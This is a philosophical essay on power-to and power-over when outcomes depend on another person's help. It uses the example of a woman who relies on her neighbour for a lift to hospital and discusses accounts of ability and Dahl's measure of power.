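# Power-to and Power-over in Judging Outcomes Achieved Through Others

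## What is being judged when someone gets a result through another

Power, in the most general sense used by social and political theorists, is a capacity to bring about outcomes. People produce some outcomes themselves, such as a cooked dinner or a mended fence. They get many others only because someone else does as they wish, as when a manager gets a report written or a patient gets an operation. These outcomes are harder to judge because another agent did the work and could have declined. It is therefore unclear whether the result shows a power of the person who wanted it and, if so, how much of the result to attribute to that person.

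A woman needs to get to the hospital across town. She cannot drive, the buses have stopped for the night, and the hospital is too far to walk to. She asks her neighbour for a lift, and he drives her there. Does she have the power to get to the hospital?

One natural answer is yes, because she got there. Another is no, because her neighbour has that power and she benefited from it for an evening. The disagreement is partly about words.

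### Outcome, compliance and three kinds of power

An outcome is a state of affairs that may or may not come about, in this case the woman being at the hospital. How she gets there is not part of the outcome unless somebody cares about it. The woman is the person whose power is in question, and the neighbour is the helper. He complies if he does what she asks or wants, whether out of kindness, fear or habit, or for payment, so he can comply without obeying anyone.

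Power-to is an agent's capacity to bring about an outcome. Thomas Hobbes gave an early version in *Leviathan* (1651), which defines a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Read (2011) points out in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* that this definition leaves the means entirely open, so eloquence and money both count, and that it doesn't mention effects on other people. The definition also applies only to beings that want things, which excludes fire's power to melt gold. The power of agents is at heart what Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, calls the capacity to obtain what one might want.

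Power-over is the capacity to get another agent to act as one wishes, or to affect that agent as one wishes. In the classic wording, from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl called this his intuitive idea of power and offered a separate, formal definition to capture it. Ekström and Stevanovic (2023) report in *Conversation analysis and power* that many writers use "power over" as a synonym for domination. The neutral sense is wider and includes a nurse getting a frightened patient to hold still.

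By Dahl's definition, the woman seems to have had power over her neighbour, because he was going to spend the evening at home and drove because she asked. It doesn't matter that he was happy to go, because, as Read notes, the definition doesn't require B to act against B's own preferences. Max Weber's older definition gives a different result, because it defines power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance. The neighbour didn't resist, so the drive is hardly any evidence of what would have happened if he had. The form of words doesn't settle the matter either. Ekström and Stevanovic place requests alongside orders and commands as typical ways of exercising power-over, but they add that people also use imperatives to make offers and invitations.

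Power-with is a capacity to bring about an outcome with the assistance of others. According to Parietti's *On the Concept of Power* (2015), the phrase seems to go back to a 1925 paper by Mary Follett. Some writers use it only for groups that organise around a common concern, and *Power through*, a paper on empowerment, defines it this way. Abizadeh's *The Grammar of Social Power* (2023) uses it more broadly. It defines an agent's social power, within a given social structure, as a capacity to effect outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. Either group may be empty. In the hospital case, the agent is the woman, the outcome is her arrival, one person assists her and nobody resists. If the neighbour's wife hid the car keys, she would belong to the resisting group.

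The political theorist Hanna Pitkin set out the distinction between power-to and power-over in 1972. She started from the word's relation to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, to be able, and concluded that power is "capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal". A person alone on an island can have the power to do something, but having power over someone requires another person. Scholars have long disputed whether one concept reduces to the other, and they also disagree about Pitkin's own view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) lists her among those who hold that the two are fundamentally different concepts, while Parietti cites her as the forerunner of the argument that power-over depends on power-to.

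A judge can use all three labels without settling that dispute. The philosopher Amy Allen, whom Parietti quotes, saw them as distinguishable features of a situation, not separate types of power. The drive to the hospital fits her description well enough. The woman may have the power to get there, and if she does, she has it with the neighbour's help. She may or may not also have some power over him.

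### Four claims that "credit" runs together

Someone who gives the woman credit for reaching the hospital could mean any of these:

- She can drive there.
- She can get herself there.
- She brought it about this time.
- She deserves praise for it.

"She can drive there" is false even if the neighbour drives her every night for a year, because it is a claim about her skill, and the neighbour is the one who can drive. People easily mistake "she can't drive" for "she can't get there".

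"She can get herself there" leaves the means open. Knocking on a door is a means, and so is ringing for a taxi. Whether the claim is true depends on things that one successful trip does not reveal, such as how often the neighbour is at home and whether he would say yes at three in the morning. It can also be true of a woman who never goes near the hospital. Vinten (2025), in *Power*, insists on keeping a power apart from its exercise for this reason, and borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Hacker: nearly everyone has the ability to kill another human being, and few ever use it. (Exactly what it takes to have an ability is a subject of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes abilities as one kind of power, marked off from the rest by further conditions.)

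"She brought it about this time" is a claim about a single evening, and it requires her to have been more than a cause of the outcome. Abizadeh distinguishes causing an outcome from effecting it, and gives two examples of causing without effecting. In the first, which comes from the political philosopher Peter Morriss, a man takes out his wallet to give alms and a thief robs him. He helped to cause the robbery, since it would not have happened had he kept the wallet in his pocket, but he exercised no power to get himself robbed. In the second, an aspiring leader orders her would-be followers to march and they loudly refuse. She caused the refusal but did not accomplish it. In neither case did the agent favour what happened. The woman did favour reaching the hospital, she asked the neighbour for that reason, and the neighbour drove because she asked, so on the facts given she brought it about.

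That verdict leaves open whether she *can* get there. Suppose the neighbour had been away, and a lost motorist had stopped to ask her for directions and agreed to take her. She would also have brought about her arrival by asking, but nobody planning for her next emergency would count on another lost motorist. Conversely, a woman with a devoted neighbour and a working telephone may be able to reach the hospital on a night when she decides to stay in bed.

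Whether she deserves praise for it also depends on her motive, her effort and how she treated other people. If she got her lift by threatening to report the neighbour's unlicensed extension to the council, she brought about her arrival just as much as before, but she deserves blame. If she asked politely and in good time but the car broke down halfway, she never arrived, though asking was still sensible. It helps to keep the word "power" morally neutral, as Abizadeh does in holding that having or wielding power is not inherently wrong. Otherwise we will start to treat an unattractive way of getting the lift as evidence that she lacked the power to get it, when it may be evidence that she had that power.

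### Three purposes, three verdicts

Morriss also asked why anyone needs concepts of power. In a dialogue with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward, the sociologist Steven Lukes calls this an excellent question that too few people have addressed (Hayward and Lukes (2012), in *Nobody to Shoot?*). Morriss's answer, as Lukes summarises it, is that people need these concepts in practical contexts, to know what they and others can do; in moral contexts, to know whom to hold responsible; and in evaluative contexts, to judge how far a social system lets its citizens meet their own needs and how far it leaves them free from the power of others.

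Sometimes the purpose is practical. A nurse deciding whether to send the woman home after surgery, with instructions to come back at once if she develops a fever, needs to predict whether she can get back. If the neighbour is retired, sleeps lightly and has never refused, the nurse can conclude that she can. His motives matter only as far as they help predict what he will do. A practical purpose can also shift attention from the woman to the neighbour. Brian Barry, another theorist of power, remarked that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe, and Abizadeh likewise describes the practical use of the concept as identifying the people over whom it would be useful to wield power. Anyone who wanted to make sure that the woman reached the hospital, or that she didn't, would talk to the neighbour.

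When the purpose is moral, it also matters what the woman had reason to believe. Suppose her child was ill, she stayed at home, and the delay harmed the child. "I can't drive" is a poor excuse if she had only to knock next door. But suppose the neighbour would have said yes, yet had been so consistently rude to her that she reasonably expected him to refuse. A well-informed forecaster would still say that she could have got the child there, but a fair judge of her conduct would hesitate to blame her for not trying. If she did ask, and he refused because he was watching the football, much of the blame moves to him. Lukes holds that agents can be responsible for what they fail to do as well as for what they do, including consequences they never intended.

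A town council reviewing its night transport has an evaluative purpose. The woman reaches the hospital when she needs to, so the town seems to pass the first half of Morriss's test (whether citizens can meet their needs). It does worse on the second half, because her access depends on one man's goodwill, and if he began to want favours in return, she would find it hard to refuse. Somebody two streets away with an unfriendly neighbour has no access at all. A reviewer could consistently write that the woman gets to the hospital at night and that the town has not given her the power to do so.

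Hayward and Lukes would disagree about how to describe the missing bus. Lukes speaks of power only where specifiable people or bodies could make a difference by acting or not acting, so he would look for an official who could have arranged a night service and didn't. He finds Morriss's scheme a little too narrow for such cases because the issue is political as well as moral. People want to change what happens next as well as hold someone to account for the past. Hayward argues that the analysis of power should include significant, unequal and remediable constraints even when nobody in particular is responsible for them. For the council's purposes, the entry in the report is the same under either description, namely that there is no bus.

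The nurse and the council may face the same facts about the woman and her neighbour but differ in what they can take as given. The nurse can take the neighbour as given because he will be there, but the council can't because he isn't part of what the town provides. Someone judging the mother can take him as given only as far as she had reason to. Dahl expected research on power to produce many theories of limited scope, each with a definition suited to its own problem. A judge of the hospital case probably needs only one notion of power-to and a clear statement of the purpose, which determines the conditions to hold fixed.

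### The questions in order

Once the purpose is clear, five questions remain. Their order matters because dividing the credit for a power makes little sense until we know the power exists.

1. Is there an ability at all? If the woman tried, would she reach the hospital across the range of evenings that matter, or did it merely come off once?
2. Does the ability require power over the neighbour, or is it enough that he helps willingly?
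3. Is it only luck or favour? She may have a neighbour who happens to want what she wants, or who grants a kindness that he could withdraw tomorrow.
4. Can the power exist without an order or a request? The neighbour might notice that she is ill and bring the car round before she has said a word.
5. How much of her arrival should a judge credit to her, and how much to the man who drove?

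## Deciding whether there is an ability at all

Asking whether the woman would reach the hospital if she tried comes close to a definition of ability that philosophers have defended for more than a century. G. E. Moore gave an early version in 1912, as part of an argument that people could have acted otherwise even if earlier events determine everything they do. It now goes by the name of the conditional analysis:

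> S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

A has to be an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reserves "ability" for powers that relate an agent to something she does. Driving to the hospital and getting oneself there both qualify, but being there doesn't, because it is a state. The woman fails the test for driving, because if she tried she would stall the car or hit the gatepost. She passes it for getting herself there, provided the neighbour would come when she knocked.

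### Failing to try, and trying and failing

The philosopher Keith Lehrer described a man with a pathological aversion to small round red sweets. If he chose to take one, he would, but he can't take one because his aversion prevents him from choosing to. The conditional is therefore true even though he lacks the ability. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, call such cases averted attempts. They also discuss Betty, who can't raise her arm because she is in a coma. If she tried to raise it, she would, because she could only be trying if she had already woken up.

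Aversion probably stops people from asking for favours more often than it stops them from taking sweets. Suppose the woman has such a horror of imposing on people that she couldn't knock on the neighbour's door even with a burst appendix. He would drive her to the hospital if she knocked, but she can't knock, so she can't get there. She is easy to confuse with someone who is merely embarrassed, who has the ability to get there but wouldn't knock until the pain got bad enough.

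The conditional analysis can also imply that someone lacks an ability she has. When a good golfer tries to sink an easy putt and misses, it is false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, yet she can sink putts like that one. Similarly, a flat battery on one night in February doesn't show that the woman with the helpful neighbour is stranded every night.

A recent revision suits the hospital case better than the original does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017 that S can do A if some action is "practically available" to her and trying to do it would result in her doing A. Getting to a hospital, unlike raising an arm, requires doing something else first, and the woman gets there by knocking on a door. If she can't bring herself to knock, knocking isn't practically available to her, so the proposal correctly doesn't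 count it as a way for her to get there. But "practically available" is itself a term about ability, and the proposal doesn't explain it. That is a serious gap in a theory, but it matters less to a judge, who can often tell whether somebody is able to knock on a door without a theory of ability.

### Dispositions, masks and finks

Other philosophers kept Moore's idea but gave it a different basis. They noticed that the same problem arises for objects. A fragile glass seems to be one that would break if someone struck it, but a fragile glass wrapped in foam would survive the blow and still be fragile. Philosophers call the foam a mask. A glass that would turn to steel just before a hammer landed is also fragile now, but it would lose its fragility when tested. A fink is whatever would cause such a change. Finks can also work in reverse, as when a device makes a dead wire live whenever somebody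 touches it.

If simple conditionals fail for fragility too, perhaps abilities are dispositions, and the golfer's gust of wind is another mask. Michael Fara defined the ability to do A in circumstances C as the disposition to do A when one tries to in those circumstances. Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* discusses this definition alongside Kadri Vihvelin's version, which adds that the agent must have some intrinsic property that would help cause the action if she kept it for long enough. This addition deals with finks, because a fink works by taking that property away.

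Helpers can be masked and finked as well. A willing neighbour who sleeps with earplugs in is masked. A contrary neighbour who would have offered a lift, but refuses once anybody asks, is finked, so the woman would do better to hint than to ask. Most ordinary helpers resemble the dead wire. The neighbour watching television has no inclination to drive anywhere until the knock gives him one. Strictly, the dead wire lacks the disposition to conduct, since it would acquire it only on being touched. But the wire and device together do conduct when touched, so anyone near them should treat the wire as live. The woman's claim is about what happens when she knocks, so an inclination that her knock creates serves her as well as one the neighbour already had.

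The dispositional accounts handle masks best. They have more trouble with Betty, who still seems disposed to raise her arm when she tries. Fara replied that nothing has a disposition to respond to a condition it cannot be in, so a rubber ball nailed to the wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Randolph Clarke objected that a nail surely doesn't take away a ball's bounciness. Vihvelin replied instead that an ability may be a bundle of dispositions, including those for forming intentions and reasoning about what to do, and that Betty lacks some of the bundle. Vetter and Jaster answer with a case in which a coma stops Betty from having any mental states but leaves intact every mechanism that leads from one state to the next. She would add 279 and 315 correctly if something started her off. In an important sense she still can't do the sum, because an agent with an ability must be able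 to start the process herself.

That seems right, and it matters for anyone who depends on a helper. Even if everything from the doorbell to the hospital entrance works, it is no use to a woman who cannot ring the bell. (A neighbour who checks on her unasked is a different arrangement, with a test discussed later.) The start does not always have to be a deliberate attempt. Vetter points out that people exercise abilities without trying to, as when a cyclist makes small corrections to stay upright.

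Dispositional accounts also have trouble with how often an agent must succeed. Vetter and Jaster write that Usain Bolt has the ability to run 100 metres in under 9.58 seconds, but he almost always fails when he tries, so it is odd to call him disposed to do it. Jaster later proposed the success view, which considers all the relevant possible situations where an agent intends to do A. She has the ability if she succeeds in a large enough proportion of them. This leaves the judge a good deal of room to decide what proportion is sufficient and which situations are relevant. One success in a career may be enough for a sprinting record, but it is not enough for reaching a hospital, where the relevant situations are the nights on which the agent might fall ill.

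### Able in general and able tonight

A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket has what philosophers call the general ability to serve, but lacks the specific ability. Peter Morriss made a similar distinction in the study of power. He used "ability" for what someone can do given suitable conditions, and "ableness" for what she can do in her actual conditions. A licensed driver whose car is at the garage has the ability to drive to the hospital but not the ableness.

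When an outcome comes through a helper, ability in Morriss's sense is very easy to have. Given suitable conditions, including a willing driver at the door, almost anyone who can ask for a lift can get almost anywhere. So a nurse learns very little from "she could get there if someone would take her". The informative claim is about her ableness, which depends on whether she has a neighbour who would drive her.

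An ability can extend beyond a single night without holding in all possible conditions. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, distinguishes global abilities, which hold across a large range of circumstances, from local ones, which hold in particular circumstances. In her example, Sally can sing but freezes whenever her aunt is in the room, so she has the global ability to sing but lacks the local ability to sing in front of her aunt. Conversely, someone who nearly always fails at a five-foot high jump may clear it every time in one favourable set of conditions. Whittle counts this as a local ability because the success is repeatable, unlike a single lucky jump. The woman with one devoted neighbour likewise has only a local ability. A person with money, a telephone and an easy manner, who could find a lift within ten minutes on most streets in the country, has a more global ability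 and would keep it after moving house.

Repeatability also separates an ability from a fluke. Anthony Kenny's example was a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. His second example was a pack of cards. He can pick out on request a card that is either red or black, but he can't pick out a red one on request, nor can he pick out a black one. Suppose the woman lives between two neighbours who work alternating shifts that she can't keep track of, so that one of them is always at home. She can get to the hospital whenever she likes by trying both doors, though she can't count on either neighbour in particular to take her. A judge who checked the helpers one at a time would find two unreliable men and wrongly conclude that she couldn't get there.

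*Ableness and ability* (Dowding, 1990) argues that Morriss's distinction fails as a point of logic, although a similar normative distinction matters for understanding power and liberty. Dowding's test case was the pivotal voter, the committee member whose vote decides the result because of how the others have voted. Brian Barry held that such a voter has power as ableness but not as ability, and Dowding replied that the voter has neither. Like the woman, the pivotal voter owes her position to what other people choose. But a voter usually can't make herself pivotal by asking, so the woman is better placed, since the neighbour's choice responds to hers.

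### The key and the lock

Some powers depend partly on things outside whatever has them, unlike a glass's fragility, which is in the glass itself and which circumstances merely allow to show. A key's power to open a particular door, for example, depends on the lock. If a locksmith changes the lock overnight, the key loses the power without itself changing. Whittle calls such dispositions extrinsic and explains them by a system of objects. The key and the lock each have certain properties, and because of both sets of properties the key opens the lock often enough. Vihvelin similarly distinguishes a person's narrow abilities, which an exact physical duplicate would share, from wide abilities, which also depend on the person's surroundings.

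The neighbour's driving skill is narrow, so a duplicate of the neighbour could drive too. The woman's power to get to the hospital is wide because it also depends on her surroundings. A duplicate of her in a town of strangers might not have it, and she would lose it herself, without changing, if the neighbour moved to Spain.

But the neighbour, unlike a lock, can refuse because he is tired. His willingness might be part of the woman's ability, a background condition for it, or a reason to say that the ability was never hers.

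Someone who favours denial can draw on Helen Steward's view that actions are exercises of two-way powers, which an agent can use or not use at a given moment even with everything beforehand held fixed. A glass's fragility is not such a power, because the glass has to break when the hammer hits it. If the neighbour's driving is an exercise of a two-way power, then nothing the woman does settles whether he comes, and one might conclude that her arrival is up to him. Clarke's criticism of the dispositional accounts seems to support the same conclusion. If something would stop me from doing A, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, then it isn't up to me whether I exercise my capacity to do A.

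Clarke's point justifies denying that the woman has the ability when the neighbour would refuse, because a refusal she can't prevent or get around stops her as surely as a locked gate. But when he would agree, nothing is stopping her, so it doesn't follow that she lacks the ability. Steward's point shows that his agreement isn't guaranteed, but she can have the ability without a guarantee. People are often more dependable than their cars, and a neighbour who has come on each of the forty nights someone asked him is better evidence that she can get to the hospital than a twenty-year-old hatchback in her own drive.

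Denying that the woman can get there would also mean denying many ordinary abilities. A passenger couldn't get to Paris by train, since the driver might walk out, and a surgeon couldn't operate, since the anaesthetist might. Abizadeh observes that even the power to lift boulders depends partly on other people not being disposed to prevent it, for instance because of who owns the land. The people in his example merely stay out of the way, while the neighbour does much more. That difference may well affect how much of the outcome to credit to the neighbour, but it is hard to see why it should affect whether the woman can get there.

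Treating the neighbour's willingness as a background condition is more promising. Dowding remarks in a note to *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008) that what people recognise as a cause, and what they relegate to the background, depends on the causal question they are asking. Fara's definition has a place for background conditions, in the words "in circumstances C", but a generous judge can put anything there. If C includes a willing crew and a spare rocket, for example, the woman can get to the moon. So the neighbour's willingness belongs in C only if he is actually willing on the nights the judgement is about. If nobody has checked, his willingness is an assumption, and the conclusion should state it.

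The remaining option is to include him in the description of the power. Abizadeh's formula for social power, to which *Partners and Patients* (Kolodny 2023) responds, does this by adding "with the assistance of agents X" to the description of what the agent can do. Whittle similarly treats the people involved as a single system. To find out whether she and Tom can lift a piano, she asks what "Tom-plus-myself" can do. She adds that the choice makes little difference, since a claim about a system can usually be restated as a claim about one member, with the other members described as part of the circumstances.

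This may matter more in cases that involve helpers. Suppose that Tom and his brother haven't spoken for years. Together they have the ability to lift the piano, because they would lift it if they both tried. But neither brother can get it lifted, because neither would help if the other asked. The woman and a neighbour who hated her would be in the same position. Together they could make the trip to the hospital, but it would never happen because the neighbour would refuse to drive her.

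The neighbour's skill and car make the pair capable. His willingness makes the pair's ability available to her from outside, much as the lock does for the key. It is therefore a condition of her ability, and a careful judge will name it. The judge would have reason to deny that she can get there if he were unwilling, but not merely because she needs him to be willing.

### Counting trips and counting resources

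The ability depends on how a neighbour would respond, so it can't be identified with a record of past trips, even though the record is easier to observe. Morriss used the term "exercise fallacy" for identifying a power with the occasions of its use. Parietti traces the complaint to Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's 1962 criticism of Dahl. They argued that Dahl's definition picked out power only when someone visibly exercised it, and so missed people who could keep an issue off the agenda without any display. A council that counted night-time arrivals at the hospital would similarly miss healthy residents who could get there but haven't needed to. It would also count the woman who got there only because a lost motorist once picked her up.

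The other candidate is whatever the power depends on. Whisky can intoxicate because it contains alcohol, and philosophers call the alcohol the vehicle of the power. The vehicle fallacy, also named by Morriss, is to treat the vehicle as the power itself. In the hospital case, the vehicles include a telephone, thirty pounds for a taxi, and the neighbour's goodwill and car. A woman may have all of these and still be unable to get to the hospital if the phone has no signal or she can't bring herself to use it.

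*Power, Capability and Ableness* defends reducing power to resources. Dowding claims this involves no fallacy if we measure resources relationally, so that the power of a sum of money depends on how money is distributed. Thirty pounds will get someone a taxi on a quiet Tuesday, but not at closing time on New Year's Eve, when there is one cab and everybody else in the queue has fifty. The same holds for resources that look equal, such as judges' votes. Dowding mentions studies of US state supreme courts in which decisions went with the first voters more often when judges voted in order of seniority than when they voted in reverse or random order. Each judge has one vote, but what it achieves depends partly on when the others cast theirs. He concludes that the concept of power should include strategic considerations, meaning how other people will act and respond.

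This answers Morriss up to a point. Measuring the neighbour's goodwill relationally means finding out who else calls on him at night, whether he would put the woman first, and what she could do if he didn't. Those facts establish what would happen if she asked, which is what the ability claim was about. A relational inventory of resources is therefore a respectable way to estimate an ability, and for a council with ten thousand residents it may be the only practical one. Relying on a plain inventory still commits the fallacy, and even a relational one doesn't account for a woman who has everything she needs but cannot make the call.

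### Who adjusts when the plan goes wrong

The tests so far concern whether an agent tries and whether she succeeds. Mayr and Vetter (2023), in *Adaptive abilities*, argue that this leaves out what happens in between. Someone with an ability controls how she acts as well as whether she acts. For example, a shopper who realises that the milk is on the right-hand shelf turns round, and a speaker who is running late cuts part of the talk. Mayr and Vetter call this feature adaptivity and use it to distinguish abilities from an agent's other powers.

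On their account, an ability to do A is an organised set of powers. Some are powers to do A itself, in various ways and circumstances, and to perform its component parts. The others, which they call meta-powers, include monitoring one's progress, interrupting what one is doing and weighing one goal against another. The two kinds must be connected. An archer who can shoot and can see where her arrows land still lacks the ability to hit the target if what she sees never affects how she shoots.

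They illustrate this with three archers. Anna, an expert, does everything right, but a gust carries her arrow wide. Bela, a novice with no idea what he is doing, hits the target by coincidence. Charlie, a professional, is fooling around with his equipment when a random movement sends an arrow into the target. Only Anna exercised an ability to hit the target, even though she missed and the other two hit it.

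Another of their examples involves a second person. Adam Carter, whose theory they are criticising, supposes he can annoy his father by raising an eyebrow, and then raises it at something on the news when his father isn't there. Carter holds that he has still exercised his ability to annoy his father. Mayr and Vetter disagree, because he isn't using any of his powers to adjust his behaviour to that aim, such as noticing his father's mood and trying something else if the eyebrow has no effect. So an ability to produce a result through somebody else seems to involve keeping track of that person.

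Mayr and Vetter's account extends readily to helpers, though they don't discuss them. If the neighbour finds the bridge closed on the way to the hospital and takes the ring road, that adjustment is his, and it belongs to the ability to drive there. If his car won't start and the woman thinks of a taxi, she is monitoring her own progress towards the hospital and changing the means, so the ability to get there looks like hers. If she waits while he phones around for another ride, it looks more like his ability to get her there, with her part limited to prompting him to act.

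An invented example shows that this is more than a matter of description. Suppose two women live on different streets, and each has a neighbour who can drive her to the hospital on 80 nights in 100. A taxi is available on half of the other 20. When her neighbour can't drive, the first woman rings for the taxi herself. The second never would, but her neighbour does it for her. Each reaches the hospital on 90 nights in 100, so they score the same on the success view, applied to their present streets. Now replace both neighbours with men who drive just as willingly but never think of taxis. The first woman still reaches the hospital on 90 nights, but the second does so on only 80.

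The second woman may still have some ability. Mayr and Vetter allow that there is no sharp boundary between having an ability and lacking it, and that someone in between may exercise one "to some extent". They also require only a readiness to make corrections when needed, not actual corrections. A woman who relies on one excellent neighbour may never have to change her plans, but she could still knock again if he didn't appear. Adaptivity also concerns whether and when to act, given one's other aims. She may decide that the pain can wait until morning because the children are asleep. She can make that decision herself even if she leaves every detail of the journey to the neighbour.

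### What "she can" requires

A willing neighbour can supply everything that "she can drive there" requires except the skill. If the woman had a licence but no car, he could lend her his, and she would then be able to drive there tonight using an ability she already had. But she doesn't know how to drive, and if the bridge is closed, the neighbour is the one who takes the ring road. "She can drive there" is therefore false in both the general and the specific sense.

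"She can get herself there" may still be true. For that to be true, she must be able to bring herself to ask, and asking, plus whatever she would try next if that failed, must get her there on enough of the nights that matter. A nurse could find out most of this before discharging her by asking whether she would really knock at three in the morning and what she would do if nobody answered.

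## Deciding whether power over the helper is required

The nurse wanted to know whether the woman would really knock and what she would do if nobody answered. She didn't ask whether the woman had any power over her neighbour, though an old tradition in social theory implies that the nurse should have asked. That tradition treats all social power as power over other people, so a woman who can rely only on her neighbour's willingness appears to have none, however often he drives her.

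### Overcoming resistance and making a difference

Max Weber belongs to this tradition because he defined power as the chance of getting one's way "even against resistance". The "even" means that nobody has to resist, but the person must be able to prevail if somebody does. Hobbes had gone further in *The Elements of Law* (1640). In a passage that Abizadeh quotes, he wrote that power is simply the excess of one man's power over another's, and that equal powers destroy each other when opposed. In the twentieth century, Brian Barry similarly held that an actor has more power the more opposition he can overcome, as *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) reports.

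Suppose one woman's neighbour is fond of her and drives her whenever she asks, but she could do nothing to change his mind if he refused. Another woman's neighbour dislikes her but drives her because he owes her two thousand pounds, which she could demand tomorrow. Both women reach the hospital on 90 nights in 100. On Weber's definition, only the second woman has power, because only she could get a lift from a man who didn't want to give it. The nurse would still send both women home with the same instructions, because they are equally likely to reach the hospital.

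The creditor has an advantage in that her lift doesn't depend on the neighbour liking her. But it does depend on the debt, and she would lose her power over him once he paid it off. Weber's definition describes one way a helper's compliance can be secure, but a person without that security may still be able to get the outcome.

Dahl's definition doesn't mention resistance, and it treats most willing neighbours differently. *The Concept of Power* formalises it as the chance that B responds if A does something, minus the chance that B responds if A doesn't. Dahl calls this difference M, from the German *Macht*. In his example, a student named Jones has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his teacher's polite request leaves that chance unchanged, the teacher has no power over Jones by that means. If a threat to fail him raises it to 99 in a hundred, M is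 0.98.

A polite request would also have counted if it had worked. So by this measure, a neighbour who drives the woman only when she asks is under her power, even if he is glad to go. She has no power over him only if he would have driven her anyway. The figures below are invented and ignore obstacles such as flat batteries and closed bridges.

| Neighbour | Chance he drives her if she asks | Chance he drives her if she doesn't | M | Her best chance of arriving |
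|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches television until somebody knocks | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Looks in every evening and would take her unasked | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Dislikes her | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Contrary, and refuses once anybody asks | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.60 |

The man watching television and the man who looks in every evening are equally good at getting the woman to the hospital, but she has nearly the greatest possible power over the first and none over the second. Over the contrary neighbour she has what Dahl called negative power. Dahl's example was a son who would have stayed at home on Saturday, but who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn. Asking such a man for help makes him less likely to give it, but the woman still has a fair chance of reaching the hospital if she keeps quiet and looks unwell.

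M can also be high when she cannot reach the hospital. If the only bridge is down, she can still get the neighbour to start the car and drive round the town all night. Dahl meant M to measure one person's effect on another's behaviour. It does that, but there is no reason to expect it to match her chance of reaching a hospital.

He also required A's attempt to come before B's response, a condition that is useful in practice. A company president may seem to run the firm because senior staff go along with each new policy at once, until someone discovers that the head of sales had suggested every one of them to the president beforehand. Similarly, if the neighbour had already said "shall I run you in?" and the woman replied "would you?", her question is poor evidence that she had any power over him, though she could still get there.

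### Power-over as one kind of power-to

On the rival view, the neighbour's driving is itself an outcome. If the woman can bring it about that he drives, she has the power to bring about another person's action, so power-over is a kind of power-to. Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* similarly defines agents' power over an outcome as the extent to which they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs, and it includes the shaping of social relations among the outcomes.

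Gilabert arrives at this definition by criticising a narrower one from the philosopher Rainer Forst. Forst holds that A has power over B when A can intentionally change how B thinks or acts by influencing B's reasons for acting, and he calls this noumenal power. The reasons can be good or bad, so telling the neighbour "I think my appendix has burst" exercises power over him as much as threatening to report his extension does. Gilabert objects that Forst leaves out physical force. A dictator who has a dissident shot surely has power over him, even though the dictator does not work through the dissident's reasoning.

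Gilabert's wider definition seems right about dictators, but force is of little use to someone who needs a driver. If the woman locked her neighbour in his shed, she would have a lot of power over him for the evening, but that would not get her to the hospital. An outcome achieved through a helper requires the helper to act, usually with some skill, so the relevant kind of power-over works through what he wants and believes.

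On this view, a woman who gets to the hospital by getting her neighbour to drive does have power over him, in a thin sense. But getting him to drive is a step in getting there, as turning the handle is a step in getting through a door, so power over him is not an extra requirement she has to meet.

Sometimes even that step is missing. Suppose a bus to the hospital runs from six in the morning until eleven at night and halts at every stop whether or not anyone is waiting. The woman can get to the hospital whenever she likes between those hours. The driver does what she wants, but he would have driven the same route without her. She hasn't overcome any resistance, given him a reason or changed what he does, and M is zero. She therefore has the power to get to the hospital without having power over the driver.

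The word "whether" in Gilabert's definition is also important, because it requires control of the outcome. The passenger determines whether she arrives, since she can board or stay at the stop. An anxious neighbour who bundled her into the car whatever she said would get her to the hospital more reliably than any bus, but the passenger wouldn't be determining whether she went. A person can therefore control the outcome without controlling the helper, or lack that control even when the helper is devoted to her.

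### Whether power-to is already social

Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that power-to refers to social relations and belongs to the same category of social facts as power-over. She therefore rejects the contrast drawn so far, between power-to as a property of one person and power-over as a relation between two. She concludes that a theorist can separate the two in analysis, but that they are aspects of a single concept of social power. In a sentence that Ekström and Stevanovic quote, she says that both consist in "the changing of someone else's incentive structure" and in obtaining an outcome, even when a person can achieve the outcome alone.

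Building a hut shows why this is plausible, since even someone with the wood and time to do it alone needs land that others will let them use. Peter Morriss, replying to Pansardi in 2012, found her point anticipated in Adrian Mitchell's novel *Man Friday*. Friday goes home and tells his fellow islanders that England is much colder, but that people there can live indoors only if they pay someone. The islanders ask whether the English are too foolish to build huts, and Friday explains that they can't build them because the land belongs to other people. In the hospital case too, even a woman who lived close enough to walk would depend on others not closing the footpath.

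Morriss accepted that people are interdependent but denied that this changes the concept of power. In his view, interdependence is a substantive fact about how people live, and power remains an ability. The huts can illustrate his point. An islander can build one and an English labourer can't, because of who owns the land. The difference is informative because "Can he build a hut?" is the same question in both places.

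He also thought theorists should define power-over more narrowly, and he compared a car buyer with a highway robber. The robber changes what his victim has reason to do, while a buyer who pays the asking price meets terms the seller had already set. Morriss allowed that a good haggler may be somewhat like the robber, though a professional seller presumably has a price below which he won't go. Buying also makes it difficult to add powers up. Someone with enough money for B's car or C's car, but not both, plainly has the power to buy one of them. How much power she has over B is much harder to say, since she would have no power over him after buying C's car. The same difficulty arises when a woman has thirty pounds and a choice of two taxis.

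Pansardi answered that the relational interpretation best captures how social and political theorists use the concept. She explained that she had not defined power-over exactly because she was comparing two families of definitions at a more abstract level, one based on ability and the other on relations.

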